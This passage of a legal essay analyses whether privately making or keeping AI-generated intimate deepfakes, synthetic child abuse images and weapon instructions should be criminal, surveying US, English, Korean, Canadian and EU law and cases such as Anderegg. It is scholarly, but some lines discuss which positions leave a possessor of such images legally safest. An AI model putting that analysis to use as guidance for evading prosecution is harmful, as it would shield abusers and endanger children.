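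They accept that people sometimes share responsibility for what others do, but only if they are "normatively involved" in the other person's choice. Someone is involved if they urge a friend to commit murder, advise on poisons, or supply a military flamethrower, whose core function is to cause harm. Doing something that others may imitate isn't enough. Baker (2007), in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, uses the same idea to argue against laws that punish begging on the theory that beggars make an area look unpoliced and so attract criminals, since the beggar plays no part in those crimes. Baker also treats gun possession as a remote harm, because the injury depends on the owner or someone else choosing to misuse the weapon.

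Many statutes deal with the problem by requiring an intention to use the thing for a crime, but Ferzan doubts that this solves it. Suppose Bob buys burglar's tools because he plans to break into a house. Simester and von Hirsch seem willing to count the purchase as wrong because of his plan. But Bob can still change his mind, and Ferzan argues that punishing him now relies on predicting what he will do, just as it would if he owned a crowbar for no particular reason. She also quotes the English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who warns that convicting people this early denies them the chance to repent or lose their nerve, and gives the police a lot of power. Ferzan would still let the state stop Bob, since he can hardly complain if others take his plan seriously. For a computer file, that could mean seizing the file without convicting its owner.

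Ferzan's distinction between stopping and punishing is attractive, but police would find it hard to apply because they would need to know about the plan. Requiring intention at least limits the offence to people who have decided to do something bad, whereas a ban on simple possession also covers people who are curious or careless, or who never noticed what they had.

### Four reasons for banning an image

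The possession offence with the widest support is the one covering sexual images of children, and governments have defended it in four ways.

One reason for punishing possession is that the image records the abuse of a real child, and each new viewer adds to the child's injury. This reason doesn't depend on predicting what the owner will do next, so the objections of Simester and von Hirsch hardly apply.

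Another reason to punish possession is that people who buy images of child abuse give others a motive to abuse more children. The producers choose to commit the abuse, but a customer who pays for it is also involved. The argument is weaker when the owner neither paid for the image nor asked anyone for it.

Governments also defend possession laws by arguing that the owner may show the image to a child to make abuse seem normal, or that looking at it may encourage him to abuse a child himself. Both harms depend on his later decisions, so one objection is that the state is treating a competent adult like a child.

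The remaining reason is that if fake images were lawful, a person with real ones could claim they were fake, and prosecutors might be unable to prove otherwise. Anyone who argues this way accepts that the owner of a fake may have harmed nobody, but would punish him to make it easier to convict others. Ferzan criticises over-inclusive laws of this kind. Legislators often need simple rules, such as a speed limit that also binds drivers who could safely go faster. But she doesn't think this need justifies punishing someone to whom the reason for the rule plainly doesn't apply. Lowering the burden of proof would also lead to more convictions of guilty people, but few people would accept that as a sufficient reason to lower it.

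### From *Stanley* to the PROTECT Act

The United States Supreme Court has considered all four reasons, because the First Amendment protects speech and American governments must therefore defend bans on images in court. The Court has never protected all sexual material. Under the test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if the average person, applying community standards, would find that as a whole it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A state may ban the sale of obscene material.

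In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may not punish someone for keeping obscene material at home. Police had found three reels of obscene film in Stanley's house, and Georgia defended the conviction by claiming a right to protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity. The Court answered that the state has no business telling people what they may read or watch alone at home. Later decisions held that the right to keep such material doesn't extend to buying it, carrying it across state lines or importing it, even for private use.

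*New York v. Ferber* (1982) concerned a man who had sold an undercover officer two films of young boys. The Court held that states may ban the distribution of sexual images of children even if the images aren't obscene. It reasoned that the images are a permanent record of the abuse, that circulating them makes the child's injury worse, that sales give people a financial motive to produce more, and that the images have hardly any value.

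Eight years later, in *Osborne v. Ohio*, the Court extended this to the home. The police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The justices distinguished that case because Georgia had wanted to control what went on in Stanley's mind, whereas Ohio wanted to protect children by destroying the market for pictures of their abuse. They added that the pictures permanently recorded the abuse, and that there was evidence that paedophiles used such pictures to seduce other children.

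By then computers were making it possible to produce sexual images of children without involving a real child. In 1996 Congress banned sexual images that appeared to show a minor, including computer-generated ones. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult entertainment industry, challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The law didn't require the images to be obscene, so the government had to rely on *Ferber*. The Court held that *Ferber* was about children whom producers had exploited, and an image made without a child records no abuse.

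The Court then rejected the government's other arguments. The risk that an adult might use virtual images to seduce a child didn't justify a ban, because the state can't ban material fit for adults on the ground that it may reach children. The government had shown only a remote connection between virtual images and abuse, even if the images might encourage paedophiles. The Court found it implausible that virtual images sustain the market for real ones, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if fictional pictures sold just as well. Nor could the government ban virtual images because they are hard to tell from real ones, since it may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

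The Court's answer about the market is less convincing than the others. It assumes that people abuse children to make pictures to sell. Some may abuse children for their own gratification and take pictures as well, and some collectors may want only images of real abuse. Realistic fakes wouldn't affect either group much. But if that is right, banning the fakes wouldn't protect many children either, so the government's argument fails even if the Court's answer does too.

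The 2002 decision also did not rule on Congress's separate ban on "morphed" images, which people make by altering innocent pictures of real children to look sexual, because nobody in the case challenged it. The Court remarked that morphed images affect the interests of real children and so are closer to the pictures in *Ferber*.

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which makes it a crime to produce, distribute or possess an obscene depiction of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. The Act covers computer-generated pictures, and prosecutors don't have to show that the minor exists. The obscenity requirement dealt with one of the defects the Court had found in the 1996 law, but it also meant that the possession offence covered the kind of material people may keep at home under *Stanley*.

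### *United States v. Anderegg*

Steven Anderegg's case brought these decisions together. The facts come from the Seventh Circuit's appeal decision in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (25 August 2026), in which the judges assumed, as they had to at that stage, that the government's allegations were true. Anderegg was a software engineer with a background in AI. He installed the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that enabled it to depict genitals. He wrote prompts describing what he wanted and used negative prompts, which tell a model what to leave out, to exclude adults. The model produced hundreds of photorealistic sexual images of young children. The Independent reported that his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them child sexual abuse material.

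Prosecutors charged Anderegg with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under sixteen, and possessing them. The distribution and transfer charges arose because he had allegedly sent some to a minor on Instagram, so most of his alleged conduct went well beyond Case B. A federal judge in Wisconsin, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three, and the government appealed the dismissal. It conceded that the images didn't depict an actual child and couldn't be linked to one, and that on the possession charge it would rely only on Anderegg having the images at home.

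According to the full opinion, available in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the judges had to decide whether *Stanley* covered Anderegg's situation and, if it did, whether obscene virtual images were so similar to pictures of real abuse that *Osborne* should override *Stanley*.

The government argued that *Stanley* didn't apply because the offence involved interstate commerce. It planned to prove that the laptop had crossed state lines and that Anderegg had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. The judges answered that Congress includes interstate commerce requirements mainly to give itself the power to legislate, and that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. Nearly everyone who runs a local model has downloaded it, so if a download were enough to make *Stanley* inapplicable, hardly any local user could rely on the decision.

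The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults. It relied on a sentence from a 2008 Supreme Court decision, which said that the government may criminalise possession of child pornography but not of obscene material "involving adults". The judges read the sentence as summarising the difference between *Stanley* and *Osborne*. In their view, *Stanley* depended on where the man kept the films, regardless of what they showed.

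That left the comparison with real abuse images. The government gave four reasons for treating virtual images the same way, and the court found that the Supreme Court had rejected each of them in 2002:

- On grooming, the judges accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children and that realistic AI images may prove more dangerous than the cartoons and video games of 2002. But the Supreme Court had held that a greater chance of some future crime doesn't justify banning speech.
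- The claim that such images make abuse seem normal to the people who view them had also failed in 2002. The Supreme Court had left room for evidence of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. The judges compared the government's brief with its brief in the earlier case and found the same arguments without new support.
- On the market, the government argued that banning virtual images would shrink the trade in real ones. The judges repeated the Supreme Court's reply that good substitutes would tend to drive the real images out.
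- On proof, the government said that people with real images might escape conviction, and that police would waste time searching for children who don't exist. The judges had misgivings here, given how far the technology had come, but said that only the Supreme Court could abandon its own precedent.

The court therefore held the possession offence unconstitutional as applied to Anderegg. The decision covers obscene images of children who don't exist, kept in the defendant's own home. It doesn't strike the offence down in general or affect the production, distribution and transfer charges. It also doesn't protect someone who has altered photographs of real children, since Anderegg's images had no connection to any actual child.

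*Anderegg* gives a local user less protection than the headlines suggested. A person who generates an image at home produces and possesses it at once. Under *Anderegg* the state may not punish him for keeping the image, but it can still charge him with making it. The appeal judges didn't consider whether *Stanley* also limits the production offence. A prosecutor can argue that the Supreme Court has always refused to extend *Stanley* beyond possession, even to a man who imports a film only for himself. The defence can reply that those cases all involved material moving through commerce, and that an image generated at home doesn't move anywhere. Until a court decides the point, a user is legally safest if he has the images and nobody can prove that he made them.

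Judge Lee, who wrote the court's opinion, also wrote a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. He noted that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice O'Connor warned that advancing technology might soon make the laws against real abuse images almost impossible to enforce. Justice Thomas suggested that if fakes ever prevented prosecutions, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating a narrow category of lawful speech. Lee thought that time may have come. He cited evidence that AI-generated images place a growing burden on police, and a warning that offenders may disguise photographs of real abuse to look computer-generated.

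Lee also raised a point the government hadn't made. Researchers had found hundreds of abuse images in a major dataset for training image models. If people need such pictures to train models, demand for virtual images could increase demand for real ones. That would revive the market argument in a form the Court hadn't considered in 2002. The record in Anderegg's case contained too little evidence to settle the question.

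*Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected*, the child-protection group PACT's response to the ruling, argues that AI-generated abuse images depend on existing pictures because models like Stable Diffusion learn from them. But a few hundred abuse images in a very large training set may contribute almost nothing to any one picture. The argument, like the complaint of the people in the training photographs, is much stronger against someone who collects abuse images to fine-tune a model. Even then, it supports an offence of making or obtaining that model rather than of possessing its images, because a finished image doesn't reveal which pictures the model learned from.

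### After the decision

*Anderegg* has prompted calls for the Supreme Court to step in. PACT asked the justices to revisit their 2002 decision, and in November Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, argued that *Anderegg* shows they need to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual images. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a September post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, predicted that the case would probably reach the Court. There appears to have been no rehearing, petition or trial by early December 2026. The usual ninety days for petitioning the Court ended on 23 November, but the Court can extend the deadline, and a request for rehearing restarts the ninety days.

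Other federal appeal courts have upheld convictions under the same statute without contradicting the Seventh Circuit. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit held that a jury could reasonably find three anime images obscene. Seaton relied on the 2002 decision, but the court replied that the law in that case had no obscenity requirement. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had received obscene cartoons on a computer in a state employment office. It distinguished *Stanley* because *Whorley* concerned the movement of obscene material through commerce. Under these decisions, the statute can reach a drawing as well as a photorealistic picture, and a defendant's best protection is that he only kept the image at home.

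### Does looking at such images lead to abuse?

The Supreme Court left room for better evidence, so much depends on whether viewing sexual images of children makes people more likely to abuse a child. The Seventh Circuit judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

A 2021 report by the United States Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced in federal court for possessing child sexual abuse material had engaged in aggravating conduct before or at the same time as the offence. This shows that the two often occur together in people whom the police have caught, but not that the images came first. A man who already abuses children may collect pictures because of the same sexual interest, and investigators may have found his pictures because they suspected him of abuse. The people in the report had mostly possessed images of real children, so the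 figure is weak evidence about people who have only looked at generated ones.

An earlier report from the same Commission, published in 2012, concluded that viewing such images doesn't cause people without other risk factors to commit sex offences. It also cited research in which the frequency of pornography use didn't predict reoffending among men already assessed as low risk. The question is hard, according to a 2009 psychological study that the judges quoted, because fantasies may encourage people to act, people may fantasise about things they have already done, or something else, such as a strong sex drive, may cause both.

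Studies that follow offenders over time come closer to an answer. In 2011 Michael Seto, Karl Hanson and Kelly Babchishin combined earlier studies of men convicted of online sexual offences, mostly involving abuse images. Across 21 samples with 4,464 men, about 12% had an official record of a sexual offence against a victim in person. In six samples that relied on the men's own accounts, 55% admitted to one. In nine samples with 2,630 men, followed for between one and a half and six years, 2.0% committed a new sexual offence in person and 3.4% committed a new offence involving abuse images.

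The gap between 12% and 55% shows that many offences never reach the authorities, so the 2.0% is certainly too low. Many of the men had also been through prison, treatment or supervision, which may have made them less likely to offend again. Even so, the low figure suggests that a substantial group of offenders look at images and don't go on to commit abuse in person, at least in the short term. The study didn't compare the men with similar men who had never seen such images, so it can't show whether viewing them made any difference.

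Evidence from the Czech Republic suggests the opposite of what the government argued. Sexual images of children became easy to obtain there after communism fell in 1989, and possessing them remained legal until 2007. Milton Diamond, Eva Jozifkova and Petr Weiss (2011) found that recorded sexual abuse of children fell considerably over that period. Some men may have used the images as a substitute for abuse. But much else in the country changed at the same time, including policing and people's willingness to report crimes, and national trends can't show what any individual would have done.

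None of this research deals with image generators, whose effects may differ. A local model can produce an unlimited supply of pictures tailored to the user's wishes, including the appearance of a child he knows, and this might satisfy him or strengthen a desire to act. A better study would compare men who used generated images with men who didn't but had the same sexual interests and criminal histories, and follow both groups for years. Recruitment would be difficult, since in many places taking part would mean admitting to a crime. Current evidence doesn't establish the direct connection that the Supreme Court asked the government to show, but it doesn't establish that the images are harmless either.

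### How far the reasons reach private AI files

In Case B, the child in the picture doesn't exist, so the file records no abuse, and a user who makes it on his own machine pays nobody. Demand for such images becomes demand for the models that generate them, which is only an indirect reason to ban possessing the images. The evidence that he will go on to abuse a child is uncertain, and any abuse would also depend on his own later choice. Showing the picture to a child is a different offence, and Anderegg still faces a charge of that kind.

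The problem of proof is the most serious reason left. A prosecutor who can't tell a photograph of an abused child from a picture generated on a laptop in thirty seconds may be unable to convict the person with the photograph, and the child in it remains unprotected. This argument is stronger than it was in 2002, when the difficulty was mostly a prediction. But legislators could respond without banning every virtual image. They could let a defendant escape conviction by showing that he generated the image, at least where he kept the model and the settings. Image generators start from random noise determined by a number called a seed, and a program given the same model, prompt, settings and seed will normally reproduce almost the same picture. Some programs save this information inside the image file. The Supreme Court saw serious constitutional difficulties in 2002 with making defendants prove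 that their speech is lawful, and a person who had lost the settings could be convicted through no fault of his own. Still, such a rule would be fairer to defendants than a law that punishes them whatever they can prove.

Case A, the intimate deepfake of an adult, shares more with *Osborne* than Case B does, because there is a real person to protect. The image doesn't record anything that happened to her, but people who see it may treat it as if it did, so circulation would injure her in much the way the Court described in *Ferber*. While the file stays on the user's disk, that injury is only a possibility, which depends on him later deciding to use it against her or on someone else finding it. Ferzan discusses a trained gun owner who lives alone, away from children, and who loses a gun because somebody might steal it. The law stops her doing something justifiable, whereas the user's activity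 in Case A has little value, so he has a much weaker complaint. If leaks are reasonably likely, a possession offence is easier to defend here than for most weapons. If the file is well hidden, the better reason for punishing him is the wrong that Benn and Kirkpatrick identified, which lies in making the image.

American constitutional law doesn't yet draw this distinction clearly. If the deepfake is obscene, *Stanley* appears to let the user keep it at home. Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that a deepfake that isn't obscene is largely protected speech under current doctrine, because none of the established exceptions comfortably fits AI-generated sexual images of people who didn't consent. A legislature could answer that a ban on possessing deepfakes, like Ohio's law in *Osborne*, aims to protect the person depicted, not to control the viewer's thoughts. Much would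 depend on whether judges consider an adult's interest in her likeness comparable to a child's interest in being free from abuse, and they could easily decide that it isn't. The case for punishing possession is stronger when the deepfake depicts a real child. The remark about morphed images in the 2002 decision suggests treating such a deepfake like the pictures in *Ferber*, and *Anderegg* doesn't help a user who made one.

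The weapon instructions in Case C do not record a crime or depend on a market. Real instructions are also not so hard to tell from fake ones that both should be banned. The only argument for an offence is that somebody may use them. *Stanley* is usually remembered for what it said about films, but the Court also defended the right to read. In a footnote, it allowed that compelling reasons might sometimes override the right to possess particular materials, and gave the example of a statute on defence information that could be used to injure the United States. The same reasoning might apply to working instructions for a weapon that could kill thousands.

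Under the Standard Harms Analysis, the number of people at risk could outweigh a very small chance that any one reader would act. But the same text may be useful to a chemistry student, a novelist or someone who wanted to know whether the model would answer, and its value to them depends on how much detail it contains. Simester and von Hirsch would want something that makes the reader's conduct wrong in itself, most obviously an intention to build the weapon. Requiring proof of that intention would spare people who were only curious, but the police would have to find evidence of a plan, which simple possession offences do not require. The requirement also would not answer Ferzan's objection that a person with a plan may still give it up.

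## Which laws punish creating or keeping such material in private?

A law can punish a user for sending the material to someone, making it, keeping it, or merely looking at it. Countries differ on which of these acts they punish, and most are much stricter about sexual images of children than about those of adults.

### Laws that apply only to sharing

The main US federal law on intimate deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent, including realistic fakes, which it calls "digital forgeries". If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor. The Act doesn't apply to someone who generates an image and keeps it private, unless they threaten to publish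 it.

EU law on material depicting adults is similar. *Overlapping offences, divergent logics* (Rigotti et al., 2025) explains that Article 5 of a 2024 directive on violence against women harmonises the offence of sharing intimate or manipulated material without consent. The offence covers making a deepfake only if the maker then makes it accessible to the public and this is likely to cause serious harm. Member states have until June 2027 to comply and may pass stricter laws.

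Canada's Criminal Code also punishes sharing, but its definition of an intimate image fits deepfakes badly because it refers to the circumstances at the time of the recording, and a deepfake doesn't record anything. In December 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend the offence to deepfakes. A user who shares nothing would still commit no offence.

Defamation is a civil claim with the same limit. It protects a person's reputation with others, so the claimant must show that the defendant communicated the statement to a third person. Unintended discovery is a harder question, and in cases about letters English judges have considered what the sender should have expected. In *Huth v Huth* (1915), a butler opened an envelope out of curiosity, and the court held that the sender had not published its contents. In *Theaker v Richardson* (1962), a husband opened a letter addressed to his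 wife because he took it for an election leaflet. The jury thought the sender should have foreseen this, and the Court of Appeal let the verdict stand. By analogy, a man has probably not published a deepfake if his partner finds it by searching his locked laptop, but he might have if he left it on the family computer.

### Making a deepfake of an adult

Since 6 February 2026, creating a "purported intimate image" of an adult has been an offence in England and Wales, even if the image is never shared. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added this offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, along with one for requesting such an image. *Non-consensual Intimate Images*, by the law firm Wiggin, attributes the timing to a controversy over Grok, the AI tool on the social network X, which people had used to sexualise pictures. Until then the government had faced criticism for leaving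 the offences unused. Grok is a hosted service, but the offences also apply to a person using a model at home.

Under section 66E, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intentionally created the image without the consent of the person depicted, and did not reasonably believe that the person consented. The image must look like a photograph or film of the person and appear to show an adult in an intimate state. That covers sexual acts, using the toilet, and genitals, buttocks or breasts that are exposed or covered only by underwear. Editing a real photograph is not an offence if the result shows nothing more intimate than the original and adds no other person. Brightening a nude photograph is therefore not an offence under section 66E, but editing a holiday photograph to remove someone's clothes is a clear example of one.

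The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant shared the image or planned to, or that the person depicted was distressed or even knew about it. The maker of Öhman's undiscoverable video would therefore be guilty. The defendant's motive is also irrelevant. A 2024 government proposal would have required an intention to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or to obtain sexual gratification. Under the offence that Parliament eventually passed, a man who says he was only testing what the model could do is still guilty unless he can establish a defence.

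Parliament adopted something close to Benn's view that making a sexual image of someone needs its own consent. Consent can be general, so an actor could agree in advance to a whole class of images. When deciding whether a belief in consent was reasonable, the court considers all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out. A man who assumed his girlfriend wouldn't mind is in a weak position if he could have asked her. To prove that a woman did not consent, prosecutors will normally have to ask her, which means telling her about an image she might never have discovered.

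Because the statute depends on what the image looks like, it avoids the difficulty in Kirkpatrick's distinction between depicting and simulating. The offence covers a painter's sexual picture of his neighbour if it could pass for a photograph, just as it covers a generated picture. It does not cover a crude cartoon, whether a person or a model drew it. Kirkpatrick would probably think this misses why deepfakes are wrong, but it gives courts a test they can apply without knowing how the defendant made the picture.

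A defendant can avoid conviction by proving a reasonable excuse. The Act does not define the term, and ministers must report within two years on how the defence has worked. Someone who tests image filters for a safety organisation might have an excuse, but would find it hard to justify using a real person's face.

Section 66F, the offence of requesting such an image, covers requests to particular people and requests that others can see, such as a post on a forum. It applies wherever the recipients are and whether or not anyone makes the picture. A prompt typed into a local model is not a request to any person, so the section does not seem to apply. English law on attempts covers only offences serious enough for the Crown Court to try, and section 66E is not one of them. A user whose local model refuses his prompt, or produces a face nobody could recognise, has therefore committed no offence,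 although sending the same words to a friend would have been one. Asking someone for a model fine-tuned on a woman's photographs isn't obviously a request for an image either, and Parliament has added a separate provision on *Purported intimate image generators*.

The maximum sentence for either offence is six months in prison, a fine or both. If the government brings a provision of a 2003 Act into force, the maximum prison term rises to 51 weeks for offences committed after that. According to the explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, a court can also deprive the offender of the image and anything containing it, such as a phone, laptop or hard drive.

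Prosecutors can bring a charge under section 66E up to three years after the offence, provided they act within six months of having enough evidence. The usual limit for minor offences, six months from the offence, would have protected almost anyone who hid the file. Section 66E does not cover possession, though, so a user who keeps the image cannot be prosecuted under it once three years have passed, and a friend who only receives a copy does not commit the offence. However, section 63 of the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008 makes it a crime to possess realistic pornographic images of certain extreme acts, including rape and life-threatening violence, and a deepfake can qualify.

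Scotland and Northern Ireland have no similar law on creation, though both governments are considering one, according to the online safety charity SWGfL. Most American states limit their intimate deepfake laws to sharing. Texas is an exception, making it an offence to knowingly produce a sexual deepfake of a person without that person's effective consent. If the deepfake isn't obscene, a defendant could argue, on the grounds Mei gives, that the First Amendment protects it.

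### Keeping or watching a deepfake of an adult

South Korea has gone further than England. Its original 2020 offence applied to people who made sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them. In September 2024, after reports that Telegram groups were circulating fake pictures of schoolgirls, teachers and soldiers, the National Assembly removed the requirement that the maker plan to distribute the deepfakes and raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years. It also criminalised possessing, buying, storing or viewing such material, with a maximum of three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, roughly $22,000. Shortly before the vote, legislators removed the word "knowingly" from the draft because they feared that defendants would plead ignorance, although Korean criminal law generally requires intention anyway.

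A Korean user who generates an image at home has already committed the more serious offence. For him, the possession offence mainly makes conviction easier, and it continues for as long as he keeps the file. The change matters more for other people. A friend who looks at the picture on the user's phone and keeps nothing can now be guilty. On a literal reading, a woman who opens her partner's folder to check whether she is in it can be guilty too. A sensible prosecutor wouldn't charge her, but Dubber's study of American possession laws shows why relying on prosecutors' good sense is risky.

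### Images of children who do not exist

In English law, the Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered indecent pseudo-photographs of children as well as photographs since 1994. A pseudo-photograph is an image that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. It counts as an image of a child if the predominant impression is that the person shown is under 18, even if that person does not exist. Even if the image is never shared, making an indecent pseudo-photograph of a child carries a maximum sentence of ten years, and possessing one carries a maximum of five years under the Criminal Justice Act 1988.

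English courts have also given "making" a very wide meaning. In *R v Bowden* (1999), the Court of Appeal held that a person makes an indecent photograph by downloading it, because this creates a new copy. Three years later, in *R v Smith and Jayson*, it held that deliberately calling up such an image on a screen is enough, even if the person doesn't intend to save it. A user who generates such a picture on a local model and closes the window has therefore probably made it. Deleting the file doesn't undo the making, but it can end his possession, since the court held in *R v Porter* (2006) that a person no longer possesses images he has no means of recovering.

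Drawings come under another statute, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which punishes possession of a "prohibited image" of a child, including an imaginary one, with up to three years in prison. The image must be pornographic and grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene, and must either focus on the child's genital or anal region or show one of a list of sexual acts. Under these statutes together, an English user in Case B has hardly any basis for arguing that the file is lawful.

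South Korea also punishes people for making or keeping such images, and its definition includes fictional characters who are clearly recognisable as minors. In September 2023 a court in Busan sentenced a man to two and a half years for generating about 360 images with an AI program. Press reports said he had not distributed them, so his is one of the few known convictions close to Case B.

### Exceptions for people who keep what they made

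Canada bans making and possessing sexual images of children, including imaginary children. In *R v Sharpe* (2001), John Robin Sharpe argued that the possession offence violated his freedom of expression after the authorities seized photographs and stories from him. Two lower courts agreed, but the Supreme Court upheld the offence while limiting its scope. The majority required only a reasoned apprehension of harm, not scientific proof that such material leads to abuse. That standard is much easier to meet than the direct connection American courts have required.

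The majority still thought that the offence covered some material that posed little risk to children and lay close to a person's private thoughts, such as a teenager's diary or sexual drawings. It therefore read two exceptions into the statute, which courts must apply as if Parliament had written them. One protects written or visual material that the accused alone created and keeps, solely for personal use. The other protects private recordings of lawful sexual activity that the accused made or appears in. The judges also applied both exceptions to the offence of making such material, because otherwise a person could lawfully keep a drawing that it had been a crime to draw, a gap that *Anderegg* left open in the United States.

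It is uncertain whether the first exception covers an image from a local model. The user can argue that nobody else took part, that the model is an instrument like a pencil, and that the file is private. Prosecutors can answer that he did not create the picture alone, because the model was trained on millions of other people's photographs, some perhaps recording abuse. They can add that photorealistic pictures hinder the police in a way drawings don't, and that the judges did not have such pictures in mind in 2001. Much of the Court's reasoning concerned self-expression, and a user who types a short prompt and picks the best of many results has expressed less than someone who writes a story. But the Court did not make protection depend on effort or skill.

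No Canadian appeal court appears to have decided whether the *Sharpe* exception covers a wholly generated image that the user keeps to himself. The best-known Canadian case on AI images does not settle the question. In 2023 a Quebec judge sentenced Steven Larouche to prison for using deepfake software to put children's faces onto the bodies in existing abuse videos. The *Sharpe* exception could not apply because he had altered other people's recordings of the abuse of real children.

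The current EU directive's article on *Offences concerning child pornography* requires each member state to set a maximum sentence of at least one year for possession and at least three for production. Since 2011, member states have been allowed to exempt someone who makes realistic images of a child and keeps them solely for private use, provided that the person used no pornographic material showing a real child, or an adult who looks like one, to produce them and there is no risk that they will spread.

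Image generators make both conditions harder to apply. The exception suits someone working with ordinary graphics software, who knows what went into the picture, but a user of a downloaded model usually doesn't know whether its training data contained pictures of abuse. If training counts as use "for the purpose of" producing the user's image, hardly anyone could be sure of qualifying. The "no risk" condition is also strict if courts take it literally, because Reddit users have found partners' files that, in most cases, the partners had meant to hide.

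The EU has spent more than two years revising the directive, and the private-use exception was among the main disputes. Euronews (2025) reported that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted a position in December 2024 that did not criminalise AI-generated abuse material. A coalition of child-protection groups and a trade association for online companies (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2025) proposed wording that would expressly punish possession and production "for private use". They argued that such images stimulate sexual interest in children even when they show no real child.

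The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and has them removed, made the fullest case against an exception in IWF's *No Loopholes* (2025). It argued that:

- police could not tell personal use from distribution when one person may have hundreds of images;
- viewing the images can lead to abuse in person;
- models often learn from pictures of known victims, who suffer again when someone uses their images to create new scenes;
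- legal ambiguity slows down the platforms and police officers who deal with the material.

The argument about victims is the strongest, though it applies only to some models, and the 2011 exception already excluded anyone who used real abuse images to make the picture. The link to in-person abuse is as uncertain for private AI images as research suggests it is for other material. The point about distribution is less persuasive, because prosecutors who allege distribution have to prove it anyway, and a large collection shows only that the model generates images quickly. Ambiguity is a difficulty for a platform that finds an image in someone's cloud storage, but not for files that never leave the user's disk. The foundation's figures also concern published material. It dealt with 245 reports containing AI-generated abuse images in 2024, up from 51 in 2023. The problem is growing fast online,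 but these figures don't measure how many people keep such images to themselves.

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 22 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). Jeroen Lenaers, the Dutch MEP who led the Parliament's work, writes that people who possess AI-generated abuse material have been in a legal grey area in some member states and that the material will become illegal across the EU (Lenaers (2026), in *A turning point for protecting Europe's children online*). In a statement of 23 June, the IWF also reads the agreement as criminalising possession (IWF (2026)). The clearest account of private use is from the child-protection network ECPAT, whose *A Win for Children, With More Work Ahead* (2026) states that the new definition clearly covers AI-generated content, "including when produced for personal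 use". That suggests the governments gave up the exception. But ECPAT also noted in July that work on the final text would continue for months, and that text could still exempt people who make images for private use even if the definition covers the images.

The directive is not yet law. The Parliament's civil liberties committee was due to endorse the deal on 4 November, according to the EPP Group's *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* (2026). BILL, an automated legislative tracker, records that the committee did so and that the directive awaits formal adoption by the Parliament and the Council. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) for the second November session does not list the directive among the main votes. After adoption, governments would have three years to change their criminal codes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts abuse with AI-focused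 law updates, extended justice timelines* (2026). Until then, the 2011 exception remains available, and a user in Case B could be a criminal in one member state but not in another.

### American state laws

The campaign group Enough Abuse counted 45 American states that had criminalised AI-generated or computer-edited abuse images by August 2025. Some of these laws cover only images of an identifiable real child. Texas passed one of the broadest in 2025. It punishes anyone who knowingly possesses obscene visual material that appears to show a child, whether the image shows a real child, is a cartoon or was generated by AI. Wisconsin, where Steven Anderegg faces his federal charges, passed a law against possessing obscene virtual images in 2024.

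After *Anderegg*, it is doubtful that a state can apply such a law to images that a person only keeps at home. State courts, even in Wisconsin, don't have to follow the Seventh Circuit, but they do have to follow *Stanley*, on which the Seventh Circuit based its decision. A state judge could still read *Stanley* more narrowly, as the government urged in Anderegg's case. Laws against making the images are more likely to be upheld, at least for now.

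The law is clearer if the picture shows a real child. Federal law bans possessing an image altered to make an identifiable minor appear to be engaging in sexual conduct, even if the image is not obscene. In *United States v. Mecham* (2020), a man was convicted of possession after a technician repairing his computer found pornographic pictures with his grandchildren's faces on adult bodies. The Fifth Circuit upheld the conviction, reasoning that such pictures injure the children shown even if nobody abused them to make the pictures. A user who has a local model make such a picture from a photograph of a child he knows risks the same charge.

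### Written instructions

A local language model can also produce text that is illegal to keep. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2015 makes it an offence to possess any item containing advice or guidance on sexually abusing children, and the EU agreement adds a similar offence. *Ending child sexual abuse* (Gavrilova Nikolaeva, 2026), published by the liberal group in the European Parliament, says that anyone who possesses, distributes or produces such a manual would face up to two years in prison. These manuals have very few innocent readers, so a ban on possessing them is easier to defend than a ban on all dangerous instructions.

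For the weapon instructions in Case C, the strictest law discussed here is section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000. It bans collecting, recording or possessing information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose, although Simester and von Hirsch would require something similar. The defendant can offer a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

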